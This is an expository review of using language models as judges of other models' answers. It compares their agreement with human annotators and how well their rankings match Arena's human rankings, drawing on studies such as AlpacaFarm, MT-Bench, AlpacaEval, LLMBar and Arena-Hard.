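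Later work has produced mixed results on training without human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) compares DPO models trained on GPT-4o's labels with others trained on human labels. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, the win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% with human labels. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good, with a win rate of 59.2% against 60.2%. A third approach, which used human annotation for only the 6% to 7% of the data where it would help most, did better than either on both datasets. Human labels also contain mistakes, so they do not set an upper limit on how good a model can become.

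In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), people preferred a model trained on simulated feedback to the baseline. The task was to write product descriptions that would persuade customers to buy, and participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be chance. This is one trained model on one task, so the result can't show how methods would rank, but it does show that the failure of the noisy PPO model is not inevitable.

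### Settings transfer less well than methods

Dubois and colleagues settled on a PPO penalty coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, and this tenfold difference limits what the ranking can be used for. They define a method as an algorithm together with its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. If each coefficient was the better choice for its own labels, a simulator comparing the two would rank 0.002 higher, although 0.02 is better with human labels. The table compares algorithms that were tuned separately, so its good result should not be extended to small variants of one algorithm. Dubois and colleagues consider the simulator effective for choosing a method but warn that suitable hyperparameters can differ with human feedback.

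A developer who picks PPO in the simulator still needs human labels to tune it. But the simulator can reduce the number of algorithms worth trying, and most of the savings would come from that.

### One small model and a few crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned all their models from LLaMA 7B and tested them on fairly simple instructions without follow-up questions. They acknowledge both limits, along with the small number of crowdworkers, but do not expect these to reduce the simulator's usefulness much. They still urge users to be vigilant and hope to repeat the validation with other models and data. Their optimism is plausible for similar experiments but harder to justify for much stronger models, whose answers may differ in ways that are hard for any judge to see.

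The crowdworkers were not a random sample, either. Sixteen passed a qualification test that rewarded agreement with the researchers, though the paper's discussion of limitations mentions feedback from 13. During the project, the researchers removed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker was an outlier and may have been careless, but screening workers by their agreement with GPT-4 makes the human results look more like those of a simulator partly built on GPT-4. Removing one person probably had little effect, but a new test should check quality another way.

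Another assumption is that the annotator is much more capable than the model being trained, as GPT-4 was compared with LLaMA 7B. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this will not hold for developers of the most advanced models, who have nothing stronger to use as a judge. They suggest studying what happens when the same model is both the annotator and the model being trained.

They also gave every method the same training data so that the simulated annotators' preference for answers from their own model should not favour one method over another. They note that there may be other biases they did not identify.

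People and simulated annotators can agree on a ranking even if neither rewards accuracy. The SFT model answered "Who made Berlin?" in one sentence, saying that the German people did. The PPO model trained on simulated labels produced a long history in which ancient tribes settled the area in 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". PPO with human labels gave a more sensible account, but Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in its longer answers. They say they do not know how much of the gain in win rates came from style rather than correctness.

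### Has anyone repeated the test?

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison, though later experiments have covered parts of it. The full comparison uses several methods to train one set of models on simulated feedback and another on human feedback, then has simulated judges evaluate the first set and people evaluate the second.

The closest study is *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which tested whether benchmarks for reward models predict how much people like the language models trained with them. According to LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each reward model. They then put the copies on Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which. Like the transfer test, the study used both automatic feedback and human verdicts. But every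 copy was trained with DPO, so the votes ranked reward models and could not show whether DPO would rank above or below another method.

AlpacaFarm's simulator gave DPO and PPO the same score, 46.8%, but AlpacaFarm has no human result for DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) had people compare the two methods on HH-RLHF. PPO won 45% of the comparisons, DPO won 29% and 26% were ties. The models and data were different, so this doesn't prove the simulator wrong, but it makes the missing human result more important.

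Other studies compare human and GPT-4 judgments of the same trained models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used a human study to check GPT-4's win rates on summaries from DPO, SFT and PPO models. *KTO* (2024), which introduced another training method, compares answers from KTO and DPO models against example answers written for the same prompts. People gave KTO a win rate of 72.9% and DPO 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 gave them 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not significant. Both ranked KTO first, but only the human results justified the claim that it was better, so matching rankings can hide a disagreement about whether the methods differ.

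The price of human labels only partly explains why nobody has repeated the AlpacaFarm test. At the rates Dubois and colleagues paid, labelling the 10,000 pairs and having people evaluate four methods would cost about $4,000. Training several methods twice takes additional work. A test with a newer base model would also need new pairs and new labels, because the original pairs compare answers from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B.

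## How often does a judge agree with a person on a single comparison?

Training and judging every method twice, as Dubois and colleagues did, is expensive, so researchers usually test a judge on a smaller scale. They give it pairs of answers that people have already compared and count how often it picks the same answer. In the best-known study, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with a person in about two thirds of comparisons when ties were included and in 85% when they were excluded. Two people agreed with each other about as often.

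### The MT-Bench study

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers and could call a tie. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

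On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. In comparisons where both judges picked a winner, the figures were 85% and 81%. These higher figures are the source of the often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other.

The published percentages and counts are enough to work out roughly what happened in the comparisons with ties.

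| GPT-4 and a person, opening questions | Comparisons | Same verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both named a winner | 859 | about 730 | 85% |
| At least one called a tie | 484 | about 156 | 32% |
| All | 1,343 | about 886 | 66% |

Dropping ties removes more than a third of the comparisons, and those are the ones where GPT-4 and people agreed least. It also raises the chance that a random guess agrees from one in three to one in two, because there are only two possible verdicts left. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without, so chance explains only part of the rise in agreement.

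Dropping ties can also make a weak judge look as good as a strong one. Claude v1 agreed with people only 54% of the time when ties counted, but when they were dropped it matched GPT-4 at 85%. Claude v1 often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so dropping ties left only 48% of its comparisons with people, compared with 64% of GPT-4's.

Agreement also depends on how closely matched the models are. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart. Rival training methods tend to produce closely matched models, so 70% is a better guide for them than 85%.

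Some of the disagreement may have been due to human error. When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out things they had missed. But people might also give up a sound choice after reading a fluent argument against it, and these voters saw no argument for their own side.

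### How high could agreement go?

A judge can agree with people more often than those people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters.

More generally, suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a comparison. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

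q² + (1 − q)²,

while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability q. If every comparison were equally contentious, 81% agreement between people would mean that q is about 0.89, so a perfect judge could reach 89%. If people were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no judge could do better than 81%. GPT-4's 85% lies between these limits, so it may have had some room to improve or almost none. Even this range is approximate, because leaving out ties removes different comparisons for GPT-4 than for people.

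A single vote can't show whether a comparison is contentious. *AlpacaEval* includes 20,000 human preferences from the AlpacaFarm project. About 2,500 of these are cross-annotations, in which four people judged each of some 650 pairs. *AlpacaEval* uses them to measure variance and agreement with the majority, as Dubois and colleagues did. It also measures bias, which is how often the judge's most common verdict over four runs differs from the four people's most common verdict.

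| Evaluator | Agreement (%) | Bias (%) | Variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| One person | 65.7 | 0 | 34.3 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 |

Human bias is zero by definition, so all human error is variance. GPT-4 predicts the human majority's verdict better than one person does because it is more consistent, even though its usual verdict differs from the majority's in more than a quarter of pairs. This advantage shrinks in a win rate because averaging over many comparisons removes most of the variance but not the bias. GPT-4's higher agreement on single comparisons therefore doesn't make it a better source of rankings than a group of people.

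The bias figures are probably somewhat too high, as the developers note, because four votes don't always show what most people would prefer. The same uncertainty affects the ceiling. By the reasoning above, a perfect judge would score between 66% and 83% on AlpacaEval's agreement measure, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs.

Always choosing the longer answer comes within 3.5 points of a person's agreement rate, even though this rule ignores what the answers say. An agreement rate in the mid-60s is therefore weak evidence that a judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones. A judge that does well on one kind of text may also do poorly on another. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human annotations and found that reliability varied widely with the property being judged, the annotators' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text.

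### Agreement with people is not accuracy

AlpacaEval's developers warn that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy. A judge that correctly rejected an answer because of an error the crowdworkers missed would get a lower agreement score. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need pairs in which one answer is objectively better.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could misjudge simple arithmetic. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but the two answers gave $115 and $295. GPT-4 endorsed the second, writing that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295, although it gave the correct total when asked the question directly. In a test with ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and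 included its solution in the judging prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a larger test of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They adapted 100 pairs from existing preference data and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge. In many of these, the correct answer came from a weaker model, while a stronger model or a person wrote the wrong one in response to a similar but different instruction, so the wrong answer tends to be more polished. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time.

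With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the adapted pairs, but averaged only 73.1% across the four groups of misleading ones. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised the average on misleading pairs to 80.8%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write its own answer and a list of criteria for each instruction, and reached 82.8%. Judges built on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because Zeng and colleagues had discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. Testing on misleading pairs can expose a weakness in a judge, but doesn't measure how often that weakness matters in ordinary use.

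Zeng and colleagues also compare the 94% expert agreement on LLMBar with the 63% agreement between people in MT-Bench, for which they give a chance rate of 50%. That 63% counts ties, so its chance rate is 33%. It is fairer to compare the 94% with MT-Bench's 81% agreement without ties, which reduces the gap from 31 percentage points to 13.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so current judges may have different error rates. The scores still show that a judge can agree well with people and struggle to identify the correct answer. With such a judge, a training method could rise in the ranking by making answers more polished but no more accurate.

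### When can a single verdict be trusted?

An average accuracy doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to estimate the risk of error for each comparison without using human labels. They collect several judges' probabilities for each answer and, where possible, repeat the comparison with the answers swapped or with stricter instructions. They then use a statistical model to predict each judge's response from the others'. They count it as a warning if the predictions don't clearly favour either answer, if a judge is unsure or its response differs from the predicted one, or if verdicts tend to change with the answer order or instructions.

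Ba and colleagues convert each warning to a percentile, written zᵤ, z꜀ and zₛ, and combine them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − zᵤ)(1 − z꜀)(1 − zₛ)]^(1/3).

One extreme percentile is enough to make the risk high. In one Arena comparison, the judges unanimously chose the answer that the user had voted against, so counting their votes would have made this look like one of the safest verdicts. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but sensitivity to changed conditions was at the top of its range, and the risk was 0.97.

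Across the Arena comparisons, the majority vote of 17 judges disagreed with the user's vote 34% of the time. The rate was 19.5% in the half of comparisons with the lowest risk scores and 25% in the half where the judges' votes were least divided, so the risk score identified reliable verdicts better than counting votes did. Some of the remaining disagreements aren't errors, because another user might have voted the other way.

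On LLMBar, where the correct answers are known, a panel of five judges was wrong on 37% of comparisons, and on 24% of those in the half with lower risk scores. A single GPT-4 judge from 2023 made fewer errors than the panel, so these results are better evidence about the risk score than about the best judges available.

A researcher comparing training methods can't simply discard the risky verdicts, because the remaining comparisons will tend to be easy, and two similar methods may differ mainly on the hard ones. Sending the risky comparisons to people, as Ba and colleagues propose, makes more sense.

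Unanimous judges can be wrong because they share the same faults. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this with exam questions, which have known answers. Fifty-three students collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, asking each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, in 77% of cases GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent but about as accurate.

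Ding also checked for shared mistakes across companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of their shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general habits in choosing wrong options would predict about 31% overlap, less than half the observed 67%. The sample is small, and some questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, adds that the students each wrote their own prompts and didn't record the model versions, so part of the variation may not come from the models.

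Exam questions aren't pairwise comparisons, and Ding's main result is about a model agreeing with itself. Still, the shared mistakes suggest that five judges that agree provide less evidence than five independent judges would.

### A test for replacing human annotators

There is no obvious agreement rate at which a judge becomes good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual annotators instead. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each example, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. Let ρ_judge be the share of examples on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.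 The judge beats that person if a significance test supports

ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of automatic labels. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judge does better than a certain annotator in 18, the annotator does better in 20, and they tie in 62. Counting ties for both, ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.82. With an allowance of ε = 0.2, the judge wins easily (p ≈ 0.002). With ε = 0.1, the evidence is too weak (p ≈ 0.10), and with no allowance the judge can't win, because its share is lower. So a judge that passes may be slightly worse than a person but cheap enough to be worth using.

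Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets of varied annotation tasks. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Finding one success among many combinations is easier than passing with a judge chosen in advance, so a researcher who picks the best combination should test it again on fresh examples.

The original test was designed for data in which the same people label every example, which is rare in large crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than an allowed margin. About 100 examples are often enough for this test.

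Passing shows that a judge's choices resemble those of a group of people, including any bias they share. The rule of always choosing the longer answer would probably pass the test of Calderon and colleagues on AlpacaEval's cross-annotations with ε = 0.1, if the same four people voted on every pair. It scores only 3.5 points below a person, which is clearly within the 10-point allowance given 650 pairs. It would pass despite ignoring what the answers say, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers.

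## Do automatic rankings of models match the rankings that people give?

Two judges that agree with people equally often can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. This can happen, for example, if people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons and each judge picks the same answer as people 65% of the time.

The first judge makes its mistakes at random. It wrongly gives A 14% of all comparisons (35% of the 40% that B should win) and wrongly gives B 21% (35% of the 60% that A should win). A's win rate is therefore 60 + 14 − 21 = 53%, and A still comes first.

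The second judge's mistakes mostly count against A, perhaps because A's answers are shorter. It is right half the time when people prefer A and 87.5% of the time when they prefer B. It wrongly gives 5% of all comparisons to A and 30% to B, so A's win rate is 60 + 5 − 30 = 35% and the judge ranks B first.

The agreement rate depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, but the ranking depends on the difference between them. Collecting more verdicts from the second judge would only make the 35% estimate more precise. To find out whether a judge ranks models as people do, researchers have to compare its ranking directly with a human one, which they usually take from Arena.

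### How Arena-Hard and WildBench choose their comparisons

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) designed the benchmark Arena-Hard to predict Arena's ranking. They started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers discarded topics whose prompts had few of these qualities on average, as well as individual prompts with fewer than six, and took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Most of the 500 prompts are technical problems.

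A judge such as GPT-4-Turbo compares each new model's answers with those of a reference model, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first solves the problem itself, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges every pair in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts per model and costs about $20.

The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. The paper's comparison with other benchmarks gives lower figures for 20 leading models, with a Spearman's rho of 0.93 and a Kendall's tau of 0.80. A tau of 0.80 means that Arena-Hard orders about 19 of the 190 model pairs differently from the human ranking. MT-Bench has a similar rho (0.90) but a lower tau (0.64). It also separates fewer models, with non-overlapping confidence intervals for 23% of model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard.

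The choice of prompts accounts for much of this performance. Li and colleagues used their procedure to select 250 prompts from logs of real ChatGPT conversations, and the resulting model ranking had a rho of 0.92 with Arena's. With the same judge and 250 prompts drawn at random from the same logs, rho was 0.46. However, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the prompts and judged the answers, and the researchers checked its selections against three other language models, not against people. A high correlation on technical problems is also weak evidence of how people would rank models they use mostly for advice or letters.

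Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *WildBench*, which has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers using a checklist for each task, and compares every model with three reference models of different strengths. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ratings of top models. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, so it isn't directly comparable with Arena-Hard's rho or tau.

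### Can the reference model change the order?

Comparing every model with a single reference model saves a lot of money. Comparing 18 models with each other on 500 instructions, in both orders, takes 153,000 verdicts, while comparing each with one reference takes 18,000. The resulting ranking is reliable only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers model A to model B and model B to model C, it also prefers A to C.

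Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with the reference and model B wins 55%, but B wins 55% of its comparisons with A. This could happen if the reference often gets facts wrong, and the judge prefers A to the reference for its accuracy but chooses between A and B on style when both are accurate. A ranks first with this reference, but B might rank first with another. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this pattern, because it gives each model a single strength, and the stronger model always has the better chance of winning.

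*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that non-transitive verdicts occur mostly among closely matched models, according to Brocai and Becker's summary of its main result in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). To address this, the 2025 study compared every pair of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

Brocai and Becker also looked for non-transitive verdicts in their own comparisons of school texts and student essays, which were judged by six small language models. They found virtually no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most violations involved ties, where a model judged A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. Such verdicts can be reasonable, since a judge may miss two small differences but notice them when they add up. Chatbot answers differ in more ways than essays on one topic, so cycles may be more common among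 them.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how much the correlation with Arena changes when models are compared with a single reference model instead of with each other. They ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's instructions, once from comparisons between all pairs and once from comparisons with GPT-4 alone. With GPT-4o as the judge, rho was 0.94 for all pairs and 0.95 for the single reference. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was 0.94 for all pairs and 0.93 for the single reference. A single reference is therefore good enough for ranking a varied group of models, but the test doesn't show that this holds for rival training methods, whose models are similar enough for non-transitive verdicts to matter.

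### Testing judges on whole rankings

Gera and colleagues ran the largest test of how well judges rank systems. They collected answers to Arena-Hard's 500 instructions from 63 systems and had 48 judges score them, producing 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 came from asking ten language models to judge each answer in four ways, with a score from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was good, and a comparison against GPT-4's answer.

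The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels, reached a tau of 0.83 with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts, which means it reversed about one pair of models in twelve. This figure is slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best way of prompting the judge and of averaging each model's scores after seeing the results. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 0.82.

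The method of getting a verdict from a judge model affected the ranking nearly as much as the choice of model. Most language models, though not GPT-4o, ranked systems better when they scored each answer on its own than when they compared it with GPT-4's. Skill at judging individual answers did not reliably predict skill at ranking systems. Several judges that did well on RewardBench, a test of single comparisons, did worse at ranking systems.

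Gera and colleagues calculated how far each judge's win rates for a system were above or below the human ones, averaged over the system's opponents. Many judges made the same mistakes. Most overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They also underrated a version of GPT-4, giving it a median rank of 38, while people ranked it 27th. Athene-70B is an RLHF-trained version of Llama 3 70B, so a researcher using these judges could have overestimated how much that training helped. Judges whose errors varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (r = −0.56).

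The human votes and the automatic scores came from different answers, which limits the comparison. Arena had not released the text of the answers behind its ranking for difficult prompts, so the researchers had to assume that Arena-Hard's instructions were similar enough to those prompts. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the difference in instructions.

Gao, Liu and colleagues varied the parts of an automatic benchmark one at a time. When judges simply picked the better answer, all 12 agreed more closely with Arena on Arena-Hard's instructions than on AlpacaEval's. Rho rose only from 0.91 to 0.94 for GPT-4-Turbo, but from 0.49 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B. Gao, Liu and colleagues write that Arena-Hard's instructions were always better, but their own results include exceptions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers separately and a Bradley–Terry model combined the scores,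 rho was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's instructions and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

Arena-Hard's five-point scale usually did worse than a simple choice between two answers, especially with weaker judges. Arena-Hard's success is therefore more likely due to its instructions than to its scale.

The researchers also tested whether judges that do well on single comparisons produce better rankings. They ordered the judges twice using the human preferences from AlpacaFarm, first by how often each judge agreed with people and then by how well it reproduced the human ranking of systems. The two orders differed substantially, even though they came from the same answers. The second order closely matched the one based on how well judges reproduced Arena's ranking, which involved other systems and instructions. Testing how well judges rank one set of systems may therefore help in choosing a judge for another.

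Automatic rankings were much less accurate for closely matched models. On AlpacaEval's instructions, GPT-4o's tau was 25 points lower for pairs within about 40 Arena points of each other than for all pairs. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The researchers had already excluded pairs whose human confidence intervals overlapped, so uncertainty in the human ranking doesn't explain the drop. Xu and colleagues had found a similar decline for length-controlled AlpacaEval, but they had not excluded such pairs.

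Changing the judge can also change a model's rank substantially. Kargi and Salinas point out that on Arena-Hard's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 ranks second with a 79% win rate under one judge and eighth with 49% under another. The stated margins of error are only 2 to 2.5 points because they account for the choice of instructions but not the choice of judge.

Correlations between automatic and human rankings on general chatbot questions may not hold for specialised tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on marketing ideas, reports that automatic judges' rankings typically had a correlation (rho) of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. Changing the judge also often changed the models' order, and the paper advises against using automatic judges to rank models at all.

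### Why do two studies of Arena votes seem to disagree?

Kargi and Salinas found that automatic rankings were close to human ones, while Han and Kim found that automatic rankings depended heavily on which judge was used. Both studies used Arena votes, and their judges had similarly low kappas. The table gives rho for both, since tau is usually lower than rho for the same pair of rankings. Kargi and Salinas also repeated their test on a newer release of votes, apparently the one Han and Kim used.

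| Test | Models | Judges | Spearman's rho with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargi and Salinas, main test | 55 | 8 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Kargi and Salinas, newer votes | 52 | 7 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Han and Kim, all judges | 9 | 5 | 0.22 to 0.97 |
| Han and Kim, without GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 4 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from one judge, GPT-6 Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off. Without it, the results on the newer votes are very similar.

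Much of the remaining difference in rho comes from how many models are ranked and how widely they vary in quality. In the newer test by Kargi and Salinas, the judge GPT-OSS-20B had a kappa of only 0.06 but a rho of 0.90 over 52 models. GPT-6 Luna had almost the same kappa, 0.05, but a rho of only 0.22 over Han and Kim's nine models. Han and Kim selected the systems with the most votes, which were all strong models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. People showed no statistically significant preference in 10 of the 33 pairs that had votes.

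A made-up judge shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people rank 54 models, and the judge puts the top nine in reverse order, then the next nine, and so on down the list. Within any group of nine, rho is −1. Each group adds 240 to the sum of squared rank changes, so over all 54 models

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6 × 240) / (54 × 2,915) = 0.95.

The judge gets every comparison within a group wrong but still has an excellent overall correlation, because it gets every comparison between groups right.

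Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model to explain why close pairs affect agreement and rankings so differently. If the strengths of two models differ by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

log P(stronger wins) − log P(weaker wins) = Δ.

A win for the weaker model counts in proportion to the Elo gap between the two models, so it counts 40 times as much when the gap is 400 points as when it is 10. People also disagree with each other about close pairs, and many of the errors on those pairs cancel out. An agreement rate weights all comparisons equally, so errors on close pairs can lower it a great deal while hardly changing the ranking.

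One test used simulated judges that all agreed with people in exactly 60% of comparisons. Some judges made errors equally often on close and distant pairs, while others made more of their errors on distant pairs. The more of its errors a judge made on distant pairs, the less its ranking resembled the human one.

The experiments with school texts and essays gave similar results. Brocai and Becker measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places. Consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), but consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance in 12 tests. Gemma-3-4B ranked the school texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, though it kept its verdict on just 22% of the pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano.

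This explains how a judge with a low kappa can produce a good overall ranking. But Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the models perform similarly, as models from rival training methods often do.

Han and Kim also asked whether their judges' mistakes were random. They simulated judges that had the same rates of ties and agreement as the real ones but made their errors at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range that such errors could produce. With nine systems, tau alone can't distinguish random errors from bias. A separate analysis found that individual judges were biased, consistently favouring or disfavouring particular companies' models.

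Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched voters' rankings more closely (rho of 0.97) than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did (0.78). The larger models may give more weight to correctness than voters do, but the study did not test this.

### Does a second judge help?

A researcher who has no human votes can check a ranking by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems for which people had a statistically significant preference. The two judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, each matched the human preference on 22 pairs and were wrong on the same remaining pair, so requiring their verdicts to match did not change the result.

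GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with it left eight results, of which seven were right. But this gave no answer for 15 of the 23 pairs, whereas Haiku alone would have been right on 22. Agreement with a second judge can filter out a bad judge's mistakes, but someone without human votes would not know which judge was the bad one. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, which was better than the median judge but worse than the two best judges, which both had 0.89.

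### Right order, wrong distances

A judge can put models in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them. Gera and colleagues found that when people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the judge Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. On the Elo scale, raising a win rate from 80% to 90% increases the lead from about 241 points to about 382.

Kargi and Salinas also found that all eight of their judges generally rated strong models too high and weak models too low. This is partly because people have different tastes. If 60% of voters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones, a judge that always picks the detailed answer turns a moderate lead for detailed answers into a very large one.

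The researchers blame the way a judge's scores become wins and losses. Their judges scored both answers on six criteria from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher average won. An average of 9 against 8 therefore counted as much as 8 against 2, although judges agreed with voters only 53% of the time when the scores were nearly equal and 85% when they were more than four points apart. They replaced each win or loss with a probability,

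P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)),

where s is the difference between the two scores, and they chose β to fit the human votes on other models. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, while rho changed by about 0.01 at most.

The correction lets a reader see whether a method leads by 10 points or 100, but it does little for a judge that puts two methods in the wrong order. It also depends on the judge's score differences predicting whether people will agree with it. On a French-language set of votes, two Qwen judges' score differences predicted this poorly, and the correction lowered their rho from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58.

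### A judge trained on votes

In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks a new model in under an hour, before people have voted on it. Arena trains a reward model on millions of votes from its site instead of prompting a general language model. The new model answers prompts from real Arena conversations, and the reward model scores each answer alongside another model's answer. AutoEval converts the difference in scores into a probability instead of a plain win or loss, as in the method of Kargi and Salinas. It then combines these results with human votes on the other models to rate the new model.

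To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The company reports that these ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings people later gave. Among more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart and in all pairs more than 15 points apart. Human votes could not separate models within 5 points of each other either.

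These figures are impressive for close pairs, since a model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of comparisons. Testing on later models is also stricter than testing on models that people had voted on in the training data. But the company produced these results itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of pairs in each range, which matters because distant pairs are easy to rank.

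The result also depends on human votes, which fix the ratings of the established models, so the reward model only has to place each new model among them. A laboratory that uses an ordinary judge to compare several new training methods has no such ratings to start from. The result therefore shows how well AutoEval extends an existing human ranking, which is easier than building a ranking without human votes.

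Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the best models from a large pool before a full human evaluation. As with best-of-n sampling, the selection will favour whatever the reward model overrates. The human evaluation would catch such mistakes, but not models left off the shortlist because the reward model underrated them. The company acknowledges that users' preferences also change over time, so the reward model needs regular retraining.

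### How good is the human ranking?

All these studies treat Arena's ranking as the right answer, but it reflects the preferences of people who choose to use the site, on questions they choose to ask. Voters don't have to check facts, and a single user usually decides each comparison. In Han and Kim's data, more than a quarter of the first votes in single-question conversations were ties or judgments that both answers were bad, and the researchers excluded these. Gera and colleagues add that people's preferences differ, with some wanting short answers and others wanting detail. A judge that ranks models differently from Arena may be making mistakes, or it may match the preferences of a different group of people.

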